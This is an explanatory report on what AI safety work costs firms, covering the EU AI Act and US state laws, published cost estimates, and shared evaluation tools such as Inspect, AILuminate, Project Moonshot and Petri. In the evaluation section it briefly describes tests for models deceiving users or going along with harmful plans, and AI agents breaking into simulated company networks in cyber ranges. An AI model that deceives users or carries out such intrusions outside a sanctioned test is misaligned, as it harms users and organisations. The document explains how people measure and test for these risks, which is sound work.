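# Lowering the cost of AI safety for firms: shared tests, open standards, audits and ready-made safeguards

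## What safety measures cost a firm and how the cost can fall

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) spend money and staff time on making their systems safer and on showing regulators and customers that they have done so. A company may test a model before releasing it, document how it works, hire an outside auditor, or run software that blocks harmful requests while people use the product. The law requires some of this work, and firms do the rest by choice, often because a scandal would drive customers away or because their own staff take the risks seriously.

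Much safety work is expensive because every firm does it alone. Two makers of hiring software may each pay a lawyer to read the same statute and an engineer to build nearly the same test for bias. Shared tests, open technical standards, audit services, ready-made safeguards and public funding could all lower the cost. Whether firms would then do more for safety or keep the savings depends partly on which cost has fallen and who was paying it.

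### The laws behind the duties

One European law and a group of similar American state laws create most of the legal duties. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes software for sorting CVs and scoring credit in this category. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council approved amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

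California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general models. The law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the heavier duties don't apply until 2028.

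### What a firm pays for

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do by someone trying to misuse it. The firm pays people to design the test, buys computing time to run it, and sometimes hires specialists to grade the answers, such as a chemist for a test about chemical weapons.

Required documentation ranges from a web page to a long file. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must describe it in enough detail for authorities to judge whether it complies. California requires a frontier developer to publish a shorter transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, under the statute as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also include summaries of its risk assessments.

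Quality management is routine, ongoing work. A firm writes procedures, names the people responsible for them, and keeps records showing that staff follow them. The AI Act requires this of firms that supply high-risk systems. Small suppliers may use a simpler version, but they still have to reach the same level of protection.

In an audit, an outside body checks a firm's safety claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. The AI Act has a related procedure, conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Some firms may carry out this assessment themselves, but if an outside body does it, the firm pays for it.

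The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists safeguards for preventing AI-generated sexual images of real people, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A firm pays for data cleaning and refusal training before release. It pays for filters every time someone uses the product, because a second program has to run alongside the main model. That program is often a guard model, a smaller AI model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs.

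Firms pay for legal advice more to be certain of what the law requires than to make their products safer. A firm has to find out whether its product counts as high-risk, which laws apply, and what evidence will satisfy an inspector. These answers cost more to get when guidance is missing. The same preamble says that late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities had left a compliance burden "heavier than expected". This burden is the money and staff time a firm spends to meet its legal duties and show that it has met them.

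Safety testing can cost a firm sales by delaying a product's launch. If the product would bring in €50,000 a week, a four-week delay for testing costs the firm €200,000 in sales, even if someone else provides the test for free.

Most safety measures have both fixed and marginal costs. A firm pays a fixed cost once, however many systems or users it has. A marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, which may be another model to test, another request to filter or another year of auditing.

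| Cost | Fixed part | Marginal part | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Designing the test and checking that it measures the right thing | Computing and grading for each model | EU, for high-risk systems; California and New York, under a large developer's own published framework |
| Documentation | First full description, templates | Updates, a report for each new model | EU, California, New York |
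| Quality management | Writing procedures, setting up records | Yearly upkeep | EU, for high-risk systems |
| Audits | Agreeing criteria, organising evidence | The auditor's fee each time | Illinois, yearly from 2028; EU, for some high-risk systems |
| Safeguards during use | Building or adapting a filter | Computing for every request, harmless requests blocked by mistake | EU, for systems that could foreseeably produce the banned sexual images |
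| Legal advice | Working out which duties apply | Checking again when the product or the law changes | No direct duty |
| Delay | None | Sales lost in each week of waiting | No direct duty |

States are starting to require safety work that was once voluntary. California's legislature found that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which set out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It still required large developers to publish them, because some developers reported too little. A California State Assembly committee also wanted SB 53 to require audits from 2030, which would have given a young audit industry time to grow, but the enacted version only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois then went further and required developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,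 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Voluntary work is not part of the compliance burden, but it counts towards a firm's safety investment, which is whatever the firm puts into making its AI safer. Safety investment can mean either the money spent or the safety work done, and a change in prices can alter one without altering the other. If the price of a test halves and a firm runs it as often as before, its spending on that test halves but the amount of safety work stays the same.

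### The safety tax

Some of the cost of safety never passes through the accounts at all. A filter that blocks harmless questions makes a product worse. A model that checks its own answers responds more slowly. The usual name for the whole disadvantage is the safety tax: the extra cost, or lost performance, of a safe AI system compared with an equally capable but less safe one. No government collects it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the term to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and turn it into a formula:

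s = A · Xᵅ · p⁻ᶿ

Here s is the level of safety, X is the computing power that a developer devotes to safety, p is the system's performance, and A is a constant for how productive safety work is. The exponent α determines how much extra computing power improves safety. The exponent θ measures the tax. When θ is above zero, a more capable system needs more safety work to stay as safe as it was. For example, if α = 0.5 and θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety, and the developer must quadruple the computing power it devotes to safety to restore the original level.

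The tax can also be zero or negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often, however well they drove otherwise. Design choices can still bring the tax back. A car that drives itself on city streets as well as motorways is more useful, but its maker has to spend more to keep it equally safe.

The safety tax and the compliance burden only partly overlap. Filling in a registration form adds to a firm's compliance burden without changing the product, while a firm that chooses to install a filter incurs a safety tax even though no law requires the filter. Cheaper paperwork therefore does little for a developer whose main worry is that its safer model will lose to a faster one.

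### The arithmetic of sharing

Let F be the fixed cost of a safety measure, v the marginal cost for each firm that uses it, and n the number of firms. If the firms split the fixed cost equally, each of them pays:

average cost = F/n + v

In an illustrative case, a test costs €200,000 to build and €10,000 to run, so a firm on its own pays €210,000. If 20 firms share the test, each pays €10,000 towards building it and €10,000 to run it, or €20,000 in all. The group spends €400,000 instead of the €4.2 million that 20 separate tests would cost.

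Most of the savings come from the first few firms to share the cost. When a second firm joins, the first saves €100,000, but going from 20 firms to 40 saves each of them only €5,000. However many firms join, each still pays the €10,000 it costs to run the test.

The split between F and v matters more than the total. Suppose another audit also costs a lone firm €210,000, but only €10,000 of that is preparation that firms could share, and €200,000 is for the auditor's time inside each firm. If 20 firms share the preparation, each still pays €200,500. An audit like that can only become much cheaper if the auditor spends fewer hours at each firm.

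Firms also have to fit a shared test to their own products. If this costs each firm an amount a, sharing saves money only if a is less than F(1 − 1/n), which is €190,000 in the example with 20 firms. The fitting is probably cheap for a general test of whether a model will help a hacker, but it could be expensive for a bias test of hiring software in several languages. The formula also assumes that every firm pays its share of F, but a firm that expects others to build the test anyway has a reason to wait.

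### Three changes with one name

Politicians and companies use "burden reduction" to mean that the same compliance work becomes cheaper, that somebody does it once for many firms, or that the law stops requiring it. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act contain all three changes.

One way to make required work cheaper is the partly automated questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must develop for organisations that have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights. These organisations may also refer back to a data protection assessment they have already done. Similarly, California lets a developer put the required information in its system card, the technical report that companies often publish alongside a new model. The EU's new simplified documentation form for smaller firms may also make the work cheaper by collecting the same facts in fewer pages, but if it leaves facts out, some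 of the saving comes from doing less work.

The amendments also require firms to share work along the supply chain. When a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must normally provide technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The supplier documents the system once, and every such customer can reuse that documentation.

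Other amendments remove or weaken duties. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Lawmakers also deleted two items from the information that certain firms enter in a public register. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, a delay that works like a temporary repeal.

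Removing a legal requirement does not make safety cheaper. If the law stopped requiring the €210,000 test, a firm that still wanted to run it would still pay €210,000. The change would only make it cheaper to skip the test. The careful firm might even end up at a disadvantage, because its rivals would no longer have to pay for the test. If the firms shared the test instead, each would pay €20,000 whether or not the law required it, and an undecided firm would have less reason to skip it.

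Not every duty is worth keeping, since some paperwork protects nobody and two laws sometimes require the same check. The amendments let the European Commission limit the Act's duties where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. The manufacturer still does the protective work but no longer has to prove it twice, so the change makes safety work cheaper even though it formally removes a requirement.

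### A frontier developer and a small downstream firm

In California, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, review it yearly and report on each new model. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme.

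These sums are small compared with the developer's income. For a firm with €500 million in yearly sales, the €210,000 test is about 0.04% of revenue, and the firm can spread the fixed part of the cost over several models and millions of users without a partner. Delay and lost performance probably matter more, because a few weeks can decide which company has the best model on the market.

A firm of a dozen people with €2 million in yearly sales might make CV-sorting software on top of a model it rents from a larger company. This makes it a downstream firm and the larger company its upstream provider. The American frontier laws do not apply to it because it has never trained a frontier model, but the AI Act will from December 2027, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The same test would cost it 10.5% of its revenue if it paid alone and 1% if it shared with 19 other firms. It may have no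 lawyer on staff and nobody who has written a quality management procedure.

The smaller company also cannot see inside the model it depends on. The amended Act requires it and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs. But when a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the supplier must hand over documentation unless it has clearly ruled out that use. A customer that goes ahead anyway may have to run its own tests to learn what the supplier already knows, repeating a fixed cost the supplier has already paid.

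## How large the costs are estimated to be

Published estimates of what the AI Act will cost a firm per high-risk system range from about €6,000 to €400,000. Both figures are based on the same research. They differ mostly because people counted different tasks and disagreed about how much of the work firms already do.

### The Commission's figures

The European Commission published its estimate in 2021, alongside the first proposal for the Act, and repeated it in November 2025 in a staff document on the amendments. It put the total cost to suppliers of high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus around €100 million for verifying that systems meet the requirements. For a single system, it expected documentation and information for users to cost about €8,000. Work on training data brings this to roughly €10,000, which the Commission called a theoretical maximum for companies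 that follow standard business procedures.

The Commission built its yearly total up from the cost per system. It expected firms to do about a third of the work anyway, which left an added cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It took this to be 4% to 5% of the cost of developing an average AI system, which it assumed to be €170,000. Applying that percentage to a forecast of €65 billion in European AI investment in 2025 gave about €3 billion. The Commission assumed that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, which reduced the total to between €150 million and €450 million. It then widened this range to €100 million to €500 million.

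An error at any step of the calculation affects the total. For example, if twice as many systems were high-risk, the total would double. The €65 billion figure was also the top of a range that began at €30 billion. The Commission assumed that finished technical standards would be available to firms, and it later expected costs to be about 34% higher without them.

### Where the 17% comes from

The Commission took its cost per system from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which it had commissioned. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out the study in late 2020 with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The team listed the tasks that each of five planned requirements would create, such as checking a dataset or holding a meeting. It assigned each task a time in minutes, using a method the German government uses to cost new laws,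 and multiplied that time by a wage of €32 an hour.

| Requirement | Study's estimate per system | Counted in the Commission's €10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the firm using the system pays for it |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because firms with good practices already do it |
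| All five | €29,277 | |

The total cost is €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. Of this, €10,977 is for the listed tasks, which take about 343 hours at €32 an hour. The remaining €18,300 covers a fifth of a full-time post, security testing and some extra data.

So the 17% applies to a firm that does none of this work already. For firms that already do some of it, the study estimated €18,629, or 11%. This lower figure also rests on assumptions. The study ranked industries by how heavily they use data, then assumed that the IT industry already did half the required work and that the other industries would gradually catch up.

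The cost estimate depends about as much on the hourly wage as on the number of hours. Experts at a workshop the team held said €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, but the team kept it because it was the EU average for the information and communication sector. At €64 an hour, the same work would cost about €53,000, or 31% of the price of the system.

The percentage is also probably too low for cheap systems and too high for expensive ones. The team counted a €340,000 system as two units, with twice the compliance cost of a €170,000 system, and cheaper systems as fractions of a unit. But an engineer needs about as long to read the rules for a cheap system as for an expensive one. The study's price range for custom-built systems starts at about €5,000, and 17% of that is about €850 for all five requirements, which buys less than 27 hours of work.

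### Where the €400,000 comes from

Firms also have to show that they comply, and the European Commission's study estimated the cost of two ways of doing this. In the first, an outside body examines a single product. The study put the cost at €23,000, of which €18,200 goes to the outside body and the rest pays for 150 hours of paperwork. The 150 hours is taken from the time it takes to document a laptop for EU approval. Assuming that every high-risk system would be examined this way, the study estimated a total of €727 million for the whole EU in 2025. The Commission's own estimate is only around €100 million because the Act lets most suppliers check their own systems.

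In the second procedure, an outside body audits the firm's quality management system and reviews the documents for each product. The estimate relies on Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. If the company had no quality system, it would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up, have it audited and get the product through the assessment. Keeping the system running would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee, bringing the first-year total to €264,400 to €401,450. If the company only had to upgrade an existing system, the first-year total would be €189,150 to €246,200.

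The team showed Cobbaert's figures to its workshop participants, and six of the eleven who responded thought them the most realistic. That is weak evidence for a number that people have quoted for five years, especially since the number comes from another industry.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry, made the number well known. Its report *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller), added that a typical small or mid-sized firm using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

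CEPS, which had helped produce the underlying numbers, objected two months later. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) pointed out that the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of the total, and that the 17% applies in full only to firms that do none of the required work already. Mueller's €31 billion seems to come from the study's highest scenario, as CEPS guessed. In that scenario, the law covers every AI system and no firm already does any of the required work, and the yearly costs for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. If the law covers 10% of systems and the work firms already do is deducted, the total for the same five years is €2.4 billion.

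The €400,000 estimate is harder to dismiss. CEPS thought Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400, and replied that a firm pays the full amount only if it has no quality system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Mueller confirmed the figure included the cost of a quality system. It also reports that Commission staff said they had left that cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, and that including it would be "misleading".

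The estimate then depends on how many firms already have a quality system. The Commission's view is convincing for makers of medical devices, who can hardly sell anything without one. It is less convincing for a small company selling recruitment software, and according to the study, small firms are probably less likely to have one. Even so, €400,000 is too high for a typical small firm, because it is the top of the range for a company with 100 employees and no existing quality system. For a company with 50 employees, the study gives a range of €216,000 to €319,000. The simpler quality system that the Act allows small suppliers should lower the cost further, though nobody knows by how much.

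Both figures have since been repeated without their assumptions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), which studies how firms might sidestep the Act, cites €400,000 and 17% as two ways of putting the same cost. The two are equal only for a system that cost about €2.4 million to develop. The paper also argues that such high costs give firms a reason to look for loopholes. That may well be true, but the reason is much weaker at €10,000 than at €400,000. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, was still using the larger total in the headline *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

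### What frontier developers would pay

The most detailed estimate for makers of general-purpose models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules, the strictest then under negotiation. The final Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models came later, so the estimate does not cover exactly what developers now have to do.

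The organisation assumed that, for each model, a developer would need five extra staff for three months to run its own evaluations, which comes to €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. It assumed this work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in the computing used for training. It added the price of an outside evaluation. Academics and non-profits did most of this testing at the time and charged no real market price, so the organisation estimated one using expert advice and figures from other regulated industries. It also added a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality system.

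| Computing used in training | Investment per model | Estimated compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | about €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | about €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because investment grows about 33-fold between the first and last rows, while the compliance cost less than doubles. The last row is the closest match for the models that the American laws cover, because SB 53's threshold is also 10²⁶ operations. No company had trained a model at that scale when the estimate came out.

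The exact percentages are open to doubt. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules and had an interest in showing that they would cost little. It also divided compliance costs by a total that included the full price of chips and other hardware, although a developer can reuse the chips for its next model. If GPT-4's compliance cost is compared with staff and energy alone, about €43 million, the share rises from 0.22% to 2.4%. The flat cost also includes €330,000 for a quality system, which is the upper end of the estimate that goes back to Cobbaert and the medical device.

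Even so, compliance would be a small part of the investment in the largest models. If the estimate for a 10²⁶ model were ten times too low, compliance would still take only about 0.7% of the investment. Delay, which the estimate leaves out, is probably a bigger worry. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, each week that a €2 billion model sits unused costs about €3.8 million, nearly three times the estimated cost of compliance.

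Estimates for the American state laws are hard to find. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. In New York, enforcement of the RAISE Act starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so developers do not yet have a year of spending to report. SB 53 should cost less than the draft that The Future Society priced, since it requires published frameworks and reports but no certified quality system.

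### One fixed cost, two firms

The quality-system estimate also implies that small firms would pay more relative to their size than large ones. The European Commission's study treats about half of most set-up costs as fixed, along with all of the yearly audit and the salary of the employee who looks after the system. Even the smallest firm would therefore pay about €167,000 to €236,000 in the first year. With variable costs added, a firm of ten people would pay €177,000 to €252,000, about two thirds of what a firm of 100 would pay.

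If the ten-person firm has yearly sales of €2 million, the fixed part of the cost alone equals 8% to 12% of sales. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, or about €425 million at the study's exchange rate. For a developer of that size, the same fixed cost equals 0.04% to 0.06% of revenue, so the small firm's share is about 200 times larger.

The staffing burden differs just as much between small and large firms. Maintaining the quality system takes one full-time employee, which is 10% of the workforce at a ten-person firm and 0.1% at a company of 1,000.

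A developer of that size would in practice pay more than the fixed part, because it has more people to train and more processes to document. If the variable costs kept rising at the study's rate up to 1,000 employees, it would pay €1.1 million to €1.9 million, which is still less than half a percent of its revenue. The small firm could instead choose not to make the product. Some people interviewed for the study said they might avoid regulated AI systems altogether to escape the extra costs.

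### Few estimates measure actual spending

Nearly all of these figures are forecasts, made by multiplying an assumed number of hours by a wage and adding the cost of a few purchases. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 staff document that "there are no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, because most of its rules had not yet taken effect.

Estimates of the hours needed to comply with the same rule can vary widely. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, looks at California's rules on privacy risk assessments. Officials expected compliance to take a firm 120 hours in the first year. When the analyst asked AI models to act as a compliance officer, Claude and Grok gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. The models' estimates are also guesses, so they show how uncertain the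 official number is but don't provide a better one.

Forecasts also leave out costs that are hard to predict. The 17% estimate excludes outside legal advice because firms' needs vary so much, although companies said this was an important cost. Lawyers and consultants charged €250 to €1,600 an hour, so forty hours of advice would add €10,000 to €64,000 to an estimate of €29,277. The 17% also leaves out the cost of entering the market late.

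It also estimated costs for a "normally efficient" business, and many businesses are less efficient than that. For *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, Slater-Robins (2026) interviewed two industry analysts, who said that costs depend heavily on when a firm adds its controls. One of them, David Menninger of the research firm ISG, said the biggest cost for many companies had been adding controls to systems they had already built.

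Experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggests that compliance costs may remain uncertain even after firms have paid them. The European Commission's study collected several figures for small and mid-sized firms. A 2013 forecast put the extra cost at €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2018 MicroWarehouse survey, nine out of ten of the smaller firms had spent €5,000 on preparing. In a 2020 report by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, 74% of firms had spent more than $100,000. The surveys probably reached different kinds of firms and counted different things.

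The closest thing to a record of spending on the AI Act is a European Commission survey from September 2025, which drew 44 responses from companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. These companies already had to make sure their staff understood AI well enough, and 54% said that uncertainty about what this duty required had cost them extra money. Asked how much, 36% put the extra cost at no more than €10,000 a year and 8% at more than €100,000. Almost half of the respondents had more than 750 employees, so the Commission did not use these amounts as an average for all firms and instead assumed up to €1,000 per company.

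## Shared tools and test suites for evaluating models

Evaluations are one of the easier safety measures to share, because once someone has coded a test, other firms can copy it for almost nothing. Several tools and test collections already spare firms much of the work of building tests. They help less with the cost of running a test, which can reach thousands of dollars per model, and each firm still has to work out what a score means for its own product.

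### The steps of an evaluation

A firm building a test usually starts by choosing a risk, such as its model helping a criminal break into a company's servers, and then writes tasks that measure it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, describes a common kind of task, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a server with a security hole and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The firm also needs an environment, in this case a server that the model can attack without reaching any real system.

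The firm then runs the model, usually as an agent that works in steps and uses tools such as a command line. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools and passes back the results. A poor score may only mean that the model had bad tools or too little time, so the firm tries to draw out the model's full ability by improving the scaffold, raising the limits and allowing more attempts.

A program can easily score a capture-the-flag challenge by checking whether the model returned the right text, but the score is harder to interpret. Ghanem points out that most of these challenges use only Linux servers, contain few false trails and rarely include anyone watching for intruders. A model that solves them might still fail to break into a real company's systems.

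| Step | What a firm can reuse | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Lists of common hazards | Decide which of them its product could cause |
| Write the tasks | Ready-made questions and scenarios | Add tasks for its own users and languages |
| Build the environment | Isolated servers, simulated networks | Connect its own system, check that nothing can escape |
| Run the model | Software that sends out tasks and records answers | Pay for the computing |
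| Draw out full ability | Standard tools and scaffolds | Adapt them to the model, allow enough time |
| Score | Answer keys, grading models | Check a sample of the grades by hand |
| Interpret | Other models' results | Decide whether the product is safe enough |

Shared tools help most with the technical steps between choosing a risk to test and interpreting the result. The choice and the interpretation depend on who uses the product and what could go wrong for them, and the firm usually knows more about that than any outside test designer.

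### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models. It released its free testing software, *Inspect*, in April 2024 and a free collection of tests for it that November. *Inspect* has separate parts for the tasks, the way the model works through them, and the scoring, so a firm can run the same test on a different model, or keep the tasks and change the tools. It also handles long conversations and can use a second model to grade answers that have no single correct wording.

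AISI, which still maintains the collection, says it has grown to more than 200 tests that are ready to run on any model. AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, is labelled "beta". Outside developers can add their own tests through a registry. In June 2026, the institute began publishing parts of the internal software behind its evaluations.

A firm that uses Inspect still pays for the computing, connects its own product and reads the results. It may also need more realistic test environments than Inspect provides. In early 2025, Ghanem said that Inspect's off-the-shelf environments suited small networks in which every machine can see every other. To imitate a real office network, with Windows computers, firewalls and security monitoring, the institute had to run virtual machines on its own physical servers. A firm can buy access to such a network instead of building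 one. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios with hosting included, and the company helped build the institute's own networks.

### AILuminate, Project Moonshot and Petri

For some firms, a grade that customers can understand is more useful than a toolkit. In December 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to harmful requests in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. AI models check the answers, and the chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based largely on how often it gives harmful answers compared with reference models.

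MLCommons writes the requests and runs the grading, so the firm has almost nothing to build. However, the original test consists of single requests and replies, so a good grade is weak evidence about an agent that sends emails or spends money, and the firm has to test those actions itself.

Project Moonshot is closer to what a downstream firm needs, because it can test a finished application as well as the underlying model. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by Singapore's government, released it in 2024 and maintains it. The firm connects its application, chooses from question sets with built-in scoring, and gets a report. It can also add its own questions or have people attack the application by hand. For the maker of CV-sorting software, these additions matter most, because a general question set probably won't include job applications.

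Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests behaviour that is hard to catch with a fixed list of questions, such as deceiving a user or going along with a harmful plan. It runs on Inspect. The firm describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then simulates the user and the results of any tools over a long conversation, and a judge model scores the transcript. Testing for a new concern can take minutes, while building an environment by hand might take days.

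Each conversation uses three models instead of one, which raises the cost. Staff also have to read the transcripts the judge rates worst, since it can mistake a harmless answer for a bad one. A customer or regulator may want an outside auditor to choose the situations, because Petri comes from a frontier developer that uses it on its own models.

### What a test costs to build and to run

The institute's hardest hacking test shows how much the two costs can differ. The test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, weakly defended range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the new range as having stronger security and no deliberate weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,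 2026) reports that the institute needed five months to design, build and secure it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429.

The Future Society's estimate uses salaries of about €24,000 per person per month, which gives a rough idea of what Zero Energy cost to build. At that rate, one person working on it for five months would cost about €121,000, as much as 800 runs at $168 each. Five people would cost about €604,000, or more than 4,000 runs. The institute's real team and salaries were surely different, but even at half the salary, one person's work over the five months would cost more than 400 runs.

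Sharing a test reduces this kind of cost if the test stays useful for long enough, but Zero Energy may not. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote after the results, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range can still separate weaker models from stronger ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The institute had switched safeguards off for these runs, so the range could also be used to test whether they stop an attack. But measuring the next top model will take a harder range, which somebody will have to pay to build.

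Other tests cost far more to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for testing one model or agent once:

| Test | What the model has to do | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022 prices) | Answer written questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 for models rented online |
| RE-Bench | Improve AI software in seven environments | $140 to $840 |
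| GAIA | Answer questions by using several tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers from scratch | about $9,500 |

These tests measure ability more than safety, but tests of dangerous abilities use the same kind of long task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a larger public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for nine models and nine tests, or roughly $490 for each pairing. The total is high because there were 21,730 attempts at tasks, which cost less than $2 each on average.

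Even so, the leaderboard's $40,000 paid for only one run of each pairing, which is a poor measure of reliability. On one customer-service test, agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single run, but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed on eight runs in a row. Running every pairing eight times would cost about $320,000. Firms checking a safeguard need repeated runs more than most, because a filter that fails once in eight tries is too unreliable.

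Paying more doesn't always give a better measurement. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A firm that can look up such results before it starts may save more than by negotiating a lower price for computing.

### Running fewer questions

Tests with fixed written questions can be run at much lower cost because many of the questions distinguish between models in the same way. One study of HELM found that 100 to 200 times less computing still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another study shortened a well-known knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

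Agent tests are harder to shorten because each task is long and results vary from run to run. Hugging Face reports that the best method cuts their cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, because tasks that all models pass or all models fail do little to rank them.

That method suits a buyer choosing between models better than a firm checking whether a model is dangerous. Before GPT-6 Astra, a test like Zero Energy had a success rate of zero, so the filter would have removed it just before it became informative. A safety team usually wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, which even a correct ranking doesn't show.

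A different approach keeps all the tasks available but stops testing when more runs would add little. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that the right number of questions depends on the purpose, and that a fixed number wastes money in some cases and gives unreliable answers in others. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free add-on to Inspect that works this way. As the test runs, optstop updates its estimate of the model's score and the uncertainty around it, and it stops the test when the uncertainty is small enough or has stopped shrinking. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end.

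In the institute's trials, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a typical test as 200 questions with ten repeats each, or 2,000 runs. Savings in that range would leave between 860 and 60 runs. With only 60 runs, most of the questions are never asked. That is fine for estimating an average score, but it could miss the one question in 200 that draws out a dangerous answer. Optstop partly guards against this by collecting more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

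The trials used public tests of mathematics, science and writing. Long agent tests usually start with fewer repeats, so the percentage saved will probably be lower, although each skipped run saves more.

Cutting the number of runs is safer than cutting the length of each run. The institute has found that a fixed limit on computing can make a model look less capable than it is. Some of its tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, so testers who stopped each run after a day would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures.

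### Sharing results as well as tests

If 20 firms rent the same model, one of them could run a test and share the result with the others. At present the others often can't use it, because organisations record results in different ways and leave out how they ran the test.

The same model can get very different scores on what looks like the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on one knowledge test. The difference came from the software that ran the questions. A firm that relied on the higher score could badly misjudge the model it was buying.

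Every Eval Ever is a common format for evaluation results, together with a public database. Each record lists the organisation that ran the test, whether that organisation also made the model, the settings used, and how to read the score, for instance whether a lower number is better. Where possible, it includes the individual questions and answers. Converters translate results from Inspect and two other common testing tools, so a firm that already uses one of them has little extra work.

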